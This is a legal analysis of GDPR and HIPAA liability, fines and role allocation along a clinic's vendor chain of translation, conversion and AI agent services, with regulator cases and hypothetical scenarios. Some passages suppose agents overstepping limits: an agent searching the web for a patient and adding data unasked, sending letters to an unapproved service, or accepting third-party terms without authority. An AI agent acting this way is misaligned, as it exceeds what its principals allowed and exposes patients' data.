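The patient who received the wrong drug might also have a claim under Article 82. The clinic, as controller, must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and a translated letter that omits an allergy is arguably inaccurate. But B and C are processors, so they would be liable only if they had breached the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the clinic's instructions. The patient would probably still need product liability or negligence law to claim against them.

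### Who pays the 200,000 euros?

Article 82 of the GDPR is stricter on the clinic, which is the controller, than on its vendors, which are processors. A controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing in which it is involved. A processor is liable only if it broke a rule aimed at processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. If all 1,000 patients prove a loss of 200 euros each, each remaining company is liable to them for the entire 200,000 euros.

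D is liable because of its poor security, and B because it used D without permission or a proper contract. Suppose A is liable too, because it never gave the clinic an updated list of sub-processors. C had nothing to do with the leak.

The patients claim all 200,000 from the clinic, the only company they know. To avoid liability, the clinic would have to prove that it was not responsible in any way, which would be difficult if it had never asked A for the list. Blaming a vendor would probably not be enough, because the Court of Justice held in *juris* (2024) that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. If the clinic did prove its case, the patients would have to identify and claim from A, B or D instead.

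Say the clinic pays and then seeks recourse. A court assigns 70% of the responsibility to D, 20% to B and 10% to A, treating the clinic's own share as too small to count. Under Article 82(5), the clinic can recover 140,000 from D, 40,000 from B and 20,000 from A, in line with each company's responsibility. If all three pay, the clinic gets everything back. If the court had given the clinic a 5% share, the clinic would have borne 10,000 itself.

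If D is insolvent and pays nothing, Article 82(5) has no rule for dividing its unpaid share. The clinic recovers 60,000 from A and B and bears D's 140,000 share itself, although D caused most of the damage and the clinic almost none.

The clinic may be able to claim the missing 140,000 from A under Article 28(4), which makes the initial processor fully liable for a sub-processor's failure. A could reply that B is the "initial processor" because B engaged D. But the EDPB uses the term for the company that the controller engages directly, which points to A. Even if A were right, the clinic could claim the money from B instead.

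A's other, more serious reply would be that Article 82(5) is the special rule for sharing compensation and limits A to its own 10%. The clinic would answer that it has two separate claims, one that divides the compensation by responsibility and another that makes A guarantee its sub-processors' work. The GDPR's wording does not settle this, and the EDPB's Opinion did not address compensation under Article 82. The clinic's reading seems better because "fully liable" would add very little if A never owed more than its own share, and a guarantee is most useful when the company that failed cannot pay.

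If the clinic wins, A bears €160,000. Article 28(4) protects only controllers, so A would need a claim under its own contract with B to pass on D's share. The table shows each party's final cost in euros.

| Party | D pays its share | D insolvent, recourse under Article 82(5) only | D insolvent, A covers D's share under Article 28(4) | D insolvent, A recovers D's share from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
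| Clinic | 0 | 140,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B seems the right company to bear D's share, because it chose D and could have asked whether D was insured. But a cap on A's liability could prevent that. If A's contract limits everything it owes the clinic to 30,000, and a court upholds that limit, the clinic recovers 30,000 from A and 40,000 from B and bears the remaining 130,000. Article 28(4) does not specify whether companies may cap this liability. The word "fully" counts against allowing a cap, but it could just mean that A is liable for D's failures as it would be for its own.

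The result also depends on whom the patients sue. If they had found B and claimed the 200,000 from it, B could have recovered 20,000 from A and nothing from D. B would have borne the other 180,000, and Article 28(4) would not have reduced that amount. Under Article 82 alone, then, whichever company the patients sue bears D's unpaid share.

If the patients sue all the responsible companies together, a recital allows the court to divide the compensation among them in the same case, where national law permits. The patients must still receive the full amount, so the court could not leave them with a worthless claim for 140,000 against D. The clinic, A and B would have to cover that sum between them, and the recital contains no formula for dividing it.

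## What does the record of GDPR enforcement against processors show?

Regulators fine processors directly under the GDPR, and the biggest of those fines are larger than anything OCR has collected from a contractor under HIPAA. But in two Polish cases where the regulator fined both a client and the contractor that had exposed the data, the client's fine was about 20 times the contractor's in one case and 92 times in the other. None of the fines below fell on a sub-processor as far down the chain as D.

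The table uses the regulators' own decisions and announcements. "UK" marks cases under the UK GDPR, the version of the regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The last column gives the time from the breach, or the first report of it, to the fine.

| Company | Fined as | Duty at issue | Fine | People affected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced (UK) | Processor | Security | £3,076,320 | 79,404 | 2 years 8 months |
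| Capita plc (UK) | Controller | Security | £8 million | 6.6 million, both companies | 2 years 7 months |
| Capita Pension Solutions (UK) | Processor | Security | £6 million | As above | 2 years 7 months |
| Mobius Solutions (France) | Processor | Deleting data, following instructions, keeping records | €1 million | Over 46 million | 3 years 1 month |
| Vodafone (Germany) | Controller | Checking its processors | €15 million | – | About 4 years |
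| McDonald's Polska (Poland) | Controller | Checking its processor, security, involving its data protection officer | €4,022,773 | – | About 5 years |
| 24/7 Communication (Poland) | Processor | Security, contract with a sub-processor, involving its data protection officer | €43,680 | – | About 5 years |
| Fortum (Poland) | Controller | Checking its processor, security | €1,080,000 | Over 95,000 | 1 year 9 months |
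| Pika (Poland) | Processor | Security | €55,000 | As above | 1 year 9 months |

The four years for Vodafone start in 2021, the earliest date in heise online's *BfDI record fines*. According to the law firm CMS, the McDonald's decision is under challenge or not yet final.

### Advanced

Advanced supplies software to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and to care providers. On the evening of 2 August 2022, a hacker used a customer's account to log in to Staffplan, one of Advanced's care products. Staffplan required only a username and password, with no second check such as a code sent to a phone. Within hours the hacker had gained administrator access, probably through a flaw called Zerologon that Microsoft had fixed two years earlier. The hacker copied about 19 gigabytes of data, then infected some 395 machines with ransomware.

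The stolen data came from 16 clients and included instructions for getting into the homes of 890 people receiving care there. Advanced took its systems offline to contain the attack, so 658 clients lost software they relied on, for between 18 and 284 days depending on the product. The NHS's 111 phone line had delays, and in late September the Oxford Health trust still could not use its main patient records system.

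The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK regulator, found that Advanced had bought software that scans for known flaws and used it on its corporate network, but not regularly on its health systems. Advanced installed security fixes haphazardly and could not show whether the server had the fix for Zerologon. It had a tested two-step login from spring 2021 but held it back from some products because it believed its clients would not want the inconvenience.

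The ICO found no evidence of that reluctance and did not accept it as an excuse, since Advanced could at least have advised its clients to use the login. Advanced's standard contract also required clients to protect their data, but the ICO decided that this did not reduce Advanced's responsibility. So B could not excuse poor security on the grounds that A or the clinic was careless too. D might get more leniency, because the ICO expects higher standards from a large, experienced company than from a much smaller one.

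In August 2024 the ICO proposed fining Advanced £6.09 million. According to the ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025), it lowered the amount partly because Advanced had worked with the NHS and the security services after the attack. The final fine includes a 20% discount for settling without an appeal. The penalty also binds Advanced's parent company, which makes it harder for the group to avoid paying by leaving the fine with a subsidiary that has no money. Advanced said that responding to the attack cost it more than £21 million, nearly seven times the fine.

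This was the first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR, according to Clifford Chance's *ICO fines processor after inadequate security measures lead to widespread disruption* (2025). Advanced told its clients about the attack within a day, but processors have no duty to tell the regulator, which had learned of it from news reports. A quiet leak of scanned letters from D's server would not make the news, so the regulator would depend on D's notice reaching the clinic.

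Seven months later the ICO (2025) fined two companies in the outsourcing group Capita over one attack. Capita's systems had raised an alert within ten minutes, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target of one hour. The group's pensions arm handles data for more than 600 client organisations. It paid £6 million as a processor, more than the fourteen contractors in OCR's record paid in total. Investment International's *ICO fines Capita £14m for data protection failure* reports that the regulator had first proposed fines of £20 million for the pensions arm and £25 million for the parent.

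### Processors that kept or copied too much

The French regulator, the CNIL, has fined processors for what they deliberately did with data. Mobius Solutions ran personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. It should have deleted Deezer's data when the contract ended, but it still held a copy covering more than 46 million users. Users' data later appeared on the dark web. Mobius said three employees had made the copy without its knowledge. According to the CNIL's *Data breach* (2025), the regulator held the company responsible for the employees' actions because the data was on the company's own systems.

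Mobius had also used the data to improve its own services, and argued that this was part of the contract because Deezer would benefit from a better product. The CNIL rejected the argument because no clause in the contract allowed this use. C would need a stronger justification if it kept the clinic's letters to improve its language model. Mobius had no establishment in the EU, but the CNIL classed its analysis of Deezer's users as monitoring people's behaviour, which brings a foreign company under the GDPR. The fine came to about two cents per user.

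In 2022 the CNIL fined Dedalus Biologie, a supplier of software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million. *Administrative fine in the amount of 1,5 million euros*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), describes a leak of data on nearly 500,000 people, including information on HIV and genetic diseases. Part of the case concerned excess copying when laboratories moved to new software. Dedalus's tool could only export a patient's whole file, even if the laboratory had asked for less. Haie and Sangaré-Vayssac, in *Breach of patients data leads to heavy sanctions in France*, explain that this broke the duty to follow the controller's instructions. B would have the same problem if the clinic told its vendors to remove patients' names and B's agent sent D the complete letters.

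Dedalus's fine was about 9% of its 2020 revenue of €16.3 million. A limit of 2% of turnover would have allowed only €326,000, but the €10 million maximum applied instead, so regulators can fine a small processor heavily.

### Fortum and Pika

In Poland, the energy supplier Fortum relied on a company called Pika to run its digital archive. In April 2020, Fortum complained that the archive was slow. Pika set up an additional database to speed it up and filled it with real customer data, but did not configure the server's firewall properly. Strangers found and copied the database, which held names, addresses, identity numbers and contract details for more than 95,000 people.

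Fortum learned of this from two internet users who had accessed the database, not from Pika. It first decided the risk to customers was not high, and warned them only after the Polish regulator, UODO, intervened.

Fortum's contract with Pika required Pika to encrypt the data and replace identifying details with codes, but Pika did not use the codes, did not test its safeguards, and departed from its own security policy. UODO's *Record fine imposed on controller for personal data breach* describes Pika as "directly responsible" and its negligence as gross. Yet the regulator fined Fortum 4,911,732 zloty and Pika 250,135 zloty (*Polish SA record fine of almost 1.2 million imposed on Fortum*, 2022).

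UODO fined Fortum for its own omissions. Fortum had not checked Pika's security before signing the contract and never used its right to audit. When Pika changed the archive, Fortum did not ask for a work plan or a risk analysis, although its own procedures called for supervising such changes. UODO believed proper supervision would have greatly reduced the risk.

A Warsaw court annulled both fines. Among other things, it wanted UODO to consider whether more audits could have prevented the breach. That was a fair question, because an audit before the change could not have examined a database that did not yet exist. But UODO's stronger criticism was that Fortum had asked for faster service and then ignored how Pika provided it. UODO's *The controller and the processor are responsible for the processing* (2026) reports that Poland's Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back, holding that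 the regulator had thoroughly analysed Fortum's supervision before the breach and during the change. Six years after the breach, the Warsaw court upheld both fines, according to UODO's May bulletin, *Podsumowanie miesiąca* (2026).

The clinic could easily end up in Fortum's position if it complained that translations were taking too long and A's agent responded by sending letters to a faster service. Even with a good contract with A, the clinic would need to ask what had changed and who now received the letters.

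### Vodafone

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), fined Vodafone €15 million for poor supervision of the partner agencies that sell its contracts. Employees at some agencies had invented contracts or altered existing ones at customers' expense. (A separate fine of €30 million concerned weak login checks in Vodafone's own customer portal and hotline.)

Vodafone had far more control over these agencies than the clinic has over B. According to the EDPB's *German Federal SA*, the agencies ran shops under Vodafone's brand, followed its instructions and worked on IT systems built from its hardware and software. They had also signed data processing agreements. Some still committed fraud, and the BfDI blamed Vodafone's weak checks on agencies before and after taking them on. Vodafone has since changed how it selects and audits agencies and has dropped those it caught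 committing fraud. It paid the fine without contesting it, so no court has considered how much checking Article 28 requires.

The BfDI added that companies often fail to monitor their processors adequately. A regulator could therefore find many more cases like Vodafone's if it looked for them.

### McDonald's and the missing contract

Of these cases, McDonald's Polska is the closest to the leak in the clinic's chain. The company had used 24/7 Communication for public relations, then also let it run a system for scheduling restaurant staff. 24/7 misconfigured the server and left a copy of the database open to the public. The copy contained employees' names, working hours and national identity numbers, or passport numbers where the identity number was missing.

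UODO's *Both controller and processor are responsible for the protection of personal data* (2025) holds both McDonald's and its public relations firm, 24/7, responsible. McDonald's never checked whether the firm could secure a staff scheduling system, and it never carried out the audits its contract provided for. It also put identity and passport numbers into the system when a staff number would have been enough. 24/7 had not regarded the system as its responsibility, but the regulator answered that a company's reading of its contract cannot cancel a duty imposed by law.

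During the work, 24/7 used another company's services without a sub-processing contract and signed one only after the regulator had begun investigating. B also lacked such a contract when it sent letters to D on D's standard terms. The EDPB's *Polish SA* (2025) breaks down the fines by duty, and the missing contract accounts for €10,080 of the €43,680 that 24/7 must pay. OCR's settlement with MedEvolve involved a similar failure but did not assign it a separate amount.

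UODO did not announce a fine against the other company. It did not link that company to the open server, so there may have been nothing to fine it for. The case therefore does not show what would happen to a sub-processor that caused a leak itself.

How cases begin may help explain why sub-processors rarely appear in them. Deezer, Fortum and McDonald's each reported their own breach, as the GDPR requires of a controller. An investigation that starts with a controller soon reaches its direct processor, because the controller has a contract with that processor and knows whom to blame. It reaches a sub-processor only if the processor names one or the regulator keeps asking.

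### How common are Article 28 fines?

A reliable share would need a database that records the right article and the right role for each fine. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database of more than 3,000 fines, does not do this consistently. Its entry *Vodafone GmbH* lists the full €45 million under Article 28, although two thirds of it concerned the customer portal. *24/7 Communication Sp. z o.o* lists no breach of Article 28, although the regulator found several. The summary in *Advanced Computer Software Group Ltd* wrongly describes Advanced as a controller.

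A count based on these entries would overstate the total fined under Article 28 and miss some of the cases. Official summaries can also be unclear. The CNIL fined Nexpublica France €1.7 million in December 2025, and the EDPB's *Data breach* labels the company a controller. But Nexpublica supplied software to other organisations, and its customers reported the breach.

National authorities in the European Economic Area imposed more than €1.14 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, according to PPC Land's *BfDI fines Vodafone 45 million euros over eSIM and partner fraud gaps*. Vodafone's €15 million fine for poor supervision was about 1.3% of that total, and the 2025 fines on Mobius and 24/7 together were less than 0.1%. GRIP's *CNIL issued more than €486m in sanctions during 2025* reports that the French regulator issued 83 sanctions worth €486.8 million that year. Mobius's fine was about 0.2% of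 that amount.

These percentages understate the importance of processors, because a few huge fines on technology companies dominate the totals. A single fine on TikTok made up roughly half the European figure. Most fines are small. 24/7's fine of €43,680 is tiny beside its client's, but the GDPR Enforcement Tracker ranks it 777th of 3,059, close to the top quarter.

### What the victims received

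The victims get none of the money from these fines. Vodafone's, for example, went to the German treasury. Compensation has to come from the companies or the courts, and none of the regulators' announcements mentions a court award to victims.

Capita offered 12 months of credit monitoring, which checks for signs of identity fraud. More than 260,000 people, about 4% of those whose data the hackers stole, activated it. The ICO received at least 93 complaints about the attack, and many people described anxiety and stress.

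After the attack on Advanced, the ICO received no complaints from the people affected and accepted that there was no evidence of actual harm. It could still fine Advanced because it may consider potential harm. But a court needs proof of actual damage to award compensation, so people affected by a breach serious enough for a £3 million fine could still receive no compensation.

If victims proved their damage, private claims could cost more than the fines. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has suggested about €100 for mere loss of control over personal data. At that rate, 95,000 Fortum customers could claim €9.5 million, more than eight times what the regulator fined Fortum and Pika together. This estimate assumes that Polish courts would accept the German figure and that every customer would sue, which is very unlikely for €100.

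### Do the fines reach the company at fault?

The Polish cases can look unjust because Pika and 24/7 left the servers open, but their clients received nearly all of the fines. A contractor that expects its client to take most of the penalty has less reason to spend money on security, even though the contractor is the one that can configure the firewall.

But the clients were also at fault, and the Polish regulator did not fine them simply because their contractors had made mistakes. Fortum could have asked for a plan, and McDonald's could have hired a company that knew how to run a database. Both chose their contractors and could have insisted on better work.

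The clients' faults justify a fine, but they don't explain a ratio of 92 to 1. The companies' size probably explains more of it, since fines must be proportionate and the maximum fine rises with turnover. McDonald's Polska is presumably much larger than 24/7, its public relations agency, and could easily absorb a fine that could put the agency out of business.

Size would also explain the opposite outcome in the UK cases, where the regulator fined Advanced and Capita, and its announcements mention no fines on the hundreds of organisations each served. Investigating one large processor is far more practical than investigating 658 of its customers, most of which could not have changed how it ran its servers. Nine fines are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that regulators concentrate on the largest company with a clear fault of its own.

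That rule is awkward to apply to the clinic's chain. C may be the largest company, but it had no part in the leak. The clinic, B and D are probably all small. The regulator would begin with the clinic, because the clinic would report the breach. If the clinic had never asked A who else received the letters, it would look rather like Fortum. But Fortum hired Pika itself and had asked for the faster service that led to the leak, whereas the clinic is three hops from D and can supervise it only through A and B. None of these decisions settles how much a regulator could fairly expect of the clinic.

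## Which legal role does a downstream AI service hold?

HIPAA and the GDPR both assign duties by role. This report has so far treated A, B, C and D as business associates under HIPAA and processors under the GDPR, which is the most likely reading but not the only one. If C were a controller, for example, it would have a duty to keep patients' data accurate, and the patient who received the wrong drug could try to claim compensation from C under Article 82 of the GDPR.

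Under HIPAA, a company's role depends on what it does with protected health information and for whom. Under the GDPR, it depends on who decides why and how to process the data. Companies cannot determine their role under either law by choosing a label in their contract.

| Party | Role under HIPAA | Usual role under the GDPR | What could change the GDPR role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Covered entity | Controller | Nothing in this example |
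| A | Business associate | Processor | Deciding for itself what to do with the letters |
| B | Business associate, as A's subcontractor | Processor | Keeping letters to build a product of its own |
| C | Business associate, as B's subcontractor | Processor, though the UK regulator might say joint controller | Training on the letters, or keeping them for its own purposes |
| D | Business associate, even without an agreement | Processor, even without a proper contract | Terms that let D reuse the files |

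### The agent as a means

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, regards an AI agent as a means of processing data and not as a party with duties of its own. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) gives the example of a company booking an employee's business trip. The company can have an office assistant book it, hire a travel agency, or use an AI agent. All three would use the same data and contact the same services, so the legal analysis begins the same way for each. The travel agency is a processor whether people or software do its work.

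If a secretary at the clinic posted the letters to a translation bureau, the bureau would be a processor, so B is one too.

The legal role of an outside service depends on what the agent sends it or gets from it. If a doctor's agent looks up the generic name of a drug and the service cannot link the request to anyone, the service has no role under data protection law. A service that translates a blank consent form also has no role, unless it stores the doctor's earlier requests for context. In that case, it is a processor of the doctor's data. If the form contains a patient's details, the translation service is a processor of those details. If the agent sends a patient's bill to a health insurer, the insurer is a separate controller.

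One company can therefore have different roles for different tasks. D has no role when it converts a blank form, but is a processor when it converts a referral letter. The AEPD expects the controller to document these data flows and identify each third party's role. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* lists the options as processor, sub-processor or independent controller. To identify these roles, the clinic needs to know what each vendor receives, as well as who the vendors are.

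B could keep the rules from applying to D by removing everything that identifies the patient. HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified information. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But medical letters are hard to de-identify this thoroughly, because a rare disease, a small town and the date of an operation may identify a patient without a name. B would also need a way to remove identifying details from the scanned image before D turned it into text.

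If an agent runs entirely on the clinic's own computers, the AEPD sees no further roles to assign. The clinic then has no vendors to share responsibility with, and running the agent locally may not be any safer. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can run on their own machines. Anyone who takes over an agent with access to many accounts can reach the data in all of them. The warning does not change who counts as a controller.

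### Is a model provider only a processor?

On the Spanish approach, C is a processor when it translates a letter for B. The UK regulator, the ICO, has doubts about this for "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally modify. According to its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* (August 2024), the developer chooses the training data, the model's design and the safety measures, which partly determine how the model will later handle a customer's data. A customer that can neither understand nor change these choices lacks control over part of the processing. The ICO concluded that the developer and the customer would often be joint controllers, meaning they decide the purposes and means of the processing together.

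Technology companies and trade bodies objected that developers are processors because they have too little influence over how customers use a model. One trade body also warned that the stronger party might use joint control to push duties onto the weaker one. That could easily happen to B, but C could also impose one-sided terms as a processor. In its response to the consultation, *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO kept its position that closed-access developers are unlikely to be mere processors when customers use their models. It added that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally.

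The ICO's argument seems too broad. A translation bureau trains its staff, and its clients can't check how well the staff know Portuguese, but that doesn't make the bureau a joint controller. Duhs (2026), in *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*, points out that a processor may decide "non-essential" means, such as which software to use. C's design decisions for its model look non-essential too, because C made them before any letter arrived and for all its customers.

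The argument is stronger if C makes decisions about the letters themselves, such as how long to keep them or which of its staff may read them. In the ICO's example of a developer that hosts a model for a customer, the developer is a processor if the customer has meaningful control over the important decisions, and a joint controller if the two make them together. The ICO applies the UK GDPR, so its view does not bind the authorities that would supervise a clinic in the EU.

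### When the provider keeps the letters

C might want to keep B's requests to train its next model. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation's rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. C would then be a controller for the training, while remaining a processor for the translation.

Some respondents told the ICO that a developer should remain a processor when it improves its model with a customer's data, because the customer benefits too. The ICO rejected this, much as the French regulator rejected Mobius's argument about Deezer's data. In the ICO's example, a developer acting as a processor can use the data for further training only if the customer agrees to transfer the data to the developer as a separate controller. B could not agree to that transfer on its own, because it holds the letters on the clinic's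 behalf.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules does not always become a controller. B broke the rules when it used D without permission, but D's conversion still served the clinic's purpose, so B probably remained a processor. B would become a controller if it kept the letters to compile a medical dictionary that it could sell.

Abuse monitoring is a harder case. Model providers often keep requests for a while to look for misuse. C is arguably doing a processor's security work if it does this to keep intruders away from the clinic's data, but the purpose looks like C's own if it is checking whether customers obey its rules. The AEPD lists both security and retraining as possible purposes unrelated to the original controller's, and accepts that such uses may be lawful. But if C is a controller of the medical letters, it would need its own legal basis and an exception to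 the GDPR's general ban on processing health data.

The AEPD also points out that when a model is used for several tasks, its logs hold the requests from all of them. A leak from C's logs could therefore expose more than the translations. C and B could avoid most of these problems by agreeing that C will delete each request right after answering it.

Regulators are still examining these practices. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* that it had been in contact with several global technology companies in recent weeks about agents and related model training. The commission is the lead GDPR supervisor for those companies, so its conclusions could affect many providers in C's position.

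### Joint control in the EU's courts

Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree on who will carry out which duties. People can still exercise their rights against any of them. The Court of Justice has found joint control in some unexpected places:

- In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, although it received only anonymous visitor statistics.
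- In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its site was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.
- In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising trade body was a joint controller for records of people's consent choices because it had set rules for how its members handled them. It did not need access to the data.

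*Fashion ID* is the most relevant of these cases to D. Suppose D's terms let it keep uploaded files to improve its converter. D would be a controller for that later use. B would have no control over that use, but its decision to connect D made the upload possible. A court could arguably treat B as a joint controller for the upload, even though B only wanted a text file.

The organisations behind MCP and A2A seem unlikely to be joint controllers for everything that agents send through those protocols, although *IAB Europe* raises the question. The trade body in that case set rules on what its members recorded about people and what they did with it, whereas the protocols mainly set the format of messages and leave the choice of data to their users.

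Duhs sees a trend towards treating companies as controllers to protect people's rights. He bases this partly on *Google Spain* (2014), in which Google argued that it had no control over the personal data in its search results. The Court of Justice held that Google was a controller, partly because search engines had a "decisive role" in spreading the data. Duhs infers that courts might take the same approach to other technologies that profoundly affect people. C has a better defence than Google did, because it works only on what B sends, whereas Google decided for itself to index the web. C earns money from the translation, but Duhs cites EDPB guidance that a processor's business interest in selling its service does not make it a controller.

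### Business associates and conduits

Classification is easier under HIPAA because it does not depend on who makes the decisions. C receives a letter and creates a translation, and D receives an image and creates text, so both are business associates, even if they delete everything within seconds.

The company's legal role does depend on whom it is working for. If a patient pastes the same letter into their own AI assistant, the assistant's provider is working for the patient, not the clinic, so it is not a business associate and HIPAA does not protect its copy of the letter. The GDPR would still apply to a provider in the EU, though not to the patient, who is acting for purely personal reasons.

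HHS exempts "conduits", which only carry information. Its examples in the 2013 rule include the US Postal Service, private couriers and internet providers. A conduit may store data briefly during delivery and may occasionally need to look at it to deliver it. HHS calls the exception narrow. Companies that store records fall outside it because they have an ongoing opportunity to see the data. HHS said in 2016 guidance that this includes cloud companies that hold only encrypted records and have no key.

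C and D cannot rely on the exception because they change the content of the letters instead of just delivering them. The network company that carries a letter from B to C is a conduit. A gateway that forwards agents' requests to different models might also qualify if the requests are encrypted and it cannot read them, but probably not if it reads them to choose a model or keeps a log of them.

HIPAA has no equivalent of Article 28(10). If C trained a model on the letters without permission, it would have misused PHI but would remain a business associate. An agreement may allow a business associate to use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", which probably includes some abuse monitoring. Training a general model for other customers would be much harder to justify on that ground.

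### A service that never signed an agreement

D had HIPAA duties from the moment it received the first letter, although it had signed nothing. Under HHS's 2016 guidance, a cloud company that discovers it is holding PHI must comply with HIPAA or securely return or destroy the data.

D might try to avoid this by forbidding users to upload health data. That term could help D show that it did not know it was holding such data, though it would help little once D had noticed the letters. It would not change D's role if the letters arrived anyway.

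### What model providers' terms cover

A business associate agreement with C may not cover everything C sells. In 2025, OpenAI acted as a processor for content that business customers sent through its programming interface (API). It trained on that content only if the customer opted in, but by default it kept the content for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Its business associate agreement covered only the API features that could run without keeping data. Anthropic offered business customers an agreement that excluded its free and individual plans. Google Cloud's agreement applied to a published list of products.

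If an employee of B pasted a letter into a personal chatbot account, the agreement for the company's API would therefore not cover the letter, even if the same model translated it. Providers often change which features they cover, so B would need to check each feature its agent uses.

Connected tools can also fall outside a company's agreement with its model provider. OpenAI warned developers in 2025 that data sent to another company's MCP server would be subject to that company's retention policy. Suppose B connects D's tool to C's model, and the model sends D a letter. B's agreement with C does not bind D, so B needs a separate agreement with D. If C had chosen D as part of its own service, D would be C's subcontractor, and C would need the agreement with D, even though the letter would take the same route.

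### Does autonomy change the roles?

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, distinguishes between execution and responsibility, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. An agent may carry out the work by itself, but the company that deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means is legally responsible for the processing.

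The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, rejects treating agents as legal entities. Developers and deployers do not fully control what agents do, but they still choose whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept.

However, the same report's summary lists the allocation of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the ICO's "novel" risks. The report also has limited authority because it expressly does not set out guidance or formal expectations, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*.

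Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents fundamentally challenge laws that depend on assumptions about consent, limited purposes and what counts as personal data. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, and CIANum, the country's AI and digital council, warn in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that agents raise questions about how to apply data protection law and weaken users' control over where their data go. For lawyers, the first difficulty is identifying the controller, which is also where Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* begins.

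These views can be reconciled. The regulators are right that a company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its agent, but that principle does not determine which company is responsible or in what role.

Suppose the clinic tells A only to "deal with our referral letters". A's agent detects a gap in a patient's history, searches the web for the patient and adds what it finds to the file. The clinic did not ask for this, and no employee of A decided to do it. The ICO expects that more capable agents may look for new personal data without people's knowledge, or reuse data in ways their developers did not foresee.

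An example in the ICO's 2024 paper would apply if A were a human consultant. In it, a consultancy that receives only high-level instructions and uses a lot of its own judgement could be a joint controller. If the agent's judgement counts as A's, A could become a joint controller because its customer gave a vague instruction. A would reply that the clinic chose both the agent and the vague instruction. The AEPD's approach partly supports that reply, since it traces an agent's access to data back to the controller's choice of system, the system's configuration and users' prompts.

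A's role might then depend on how much the agent decided in each case. But the companies need to know their roles before they can write the right contract or tell patients who controls their data. A could reduce the uncertainty by limiting the agent to certain sources and tasks, and by having the clinic approve those limits. The problem hardly arises under HIPAA, because A is a business associate however freely its agent acts.

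An agent could also change another company's role by accepting that company's terms. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract for its user, creating a relationship with a new controller. If B's agent accepted terms that let D reuse uploaded files, D could claim to be a controller for that use, and nobody at B might notice. D would have a weak claim to a valid agreement, because the letters concern the clinic's patients and neither B nor its agent had authority to consent for them. But if D reused the files anyway, it would still be a controller, without a lawful basis for the reuse.

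## Which assumptions of the two regimes fail when agents choose their own services?

HIPAA and the GDPR both place duties on every company in the clinic's chain, however far it is from the patients. They differ most in who controls the choice of the next subcontractor and in whether the victims receive any money.

| Question | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Covered entities and all business associates down the chain | Controllers and all processors down the chain |
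| Who approves the next hop? | The company that hands over the data | The controller, one by one or through a general authorisation with a right to object |
| Who reports a breach, and when? | Each company tells the one above it within 60 days, and the covered entity tells patients within 60 days | Processors report without undue delay. The controller tells the authority within 72 hours where feasible, and patients without undue delay if the risk is high |
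| Who pays the victim? | Nobody, though state law may allow a claim | Any responsible company, for the whole loss |
| Whom can the regulator fine? | Any company in the chain, including for violations by its legal agents | Any company in the chain, and often the controller for its processor's acts |

These rules suit companies that choose their suppliers slowly and keep them for years. The rules assume that a contract exists before data move, that instructions are written down and stay the same, that news of a breach gets back up the supply chain in time, that the harm concerns personal data, and that every company can be found and made to pay. Agents that choose their own services make all five assumptions less reliable, though not equally.

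### Contracts before data

B needs a contract with D before it sends D a letter. That is easy to arrange if a developer at B picked D months ago, but not if B's agent finds D in a registry and sends the letter a second later. Surapani and colleagues describe agents that increasingly find and combine tools as they work, instead of using a fixed set. This makes tools easier to connect, but a single task may involve several organisations that have never dealt with each other.

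Covering every possible delegation in advance requires many contracts. Suppose the clinic can call 5 services, each of them can call 5 more, and each of those another 5. Three hops would then require 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agreements. At HHS's 2013 estimate of $84 per agreement, they would cost about $13,000, but a letter that follows a single path would use only three of them.

Under HIPAA the burden on each company is limited, because none signs more than six agreements, one with the company above it and five with those below. The GDPR requires more of the clinic, which must know the names of all 155 companies and either authorise each one or have a chance to object.

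A chance to object means little if an agent chooses a service in a second. Companies' notices today are part of a much slower process. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, announced on its security web page that a company called 1Mind would be a new sub-processor from 30 May 2026, and provided a document answering clients' questions. A client can read that notice and object, but nobody could do the same for a service that an agent finds, uses once and never calls again.

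Standard terms would help with the paperwork, though signing them would not show whether D's server is secure. D could publish an agreement that clients accept online, and B's agent could refuse to send anything to a service without one. It would be safer for a person at B to accept the terms, since courts have not settled whether an agent's click binds its owner. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for controllers and processors include an optional clause that lets a new company join an existing contract if all existing parties agree.

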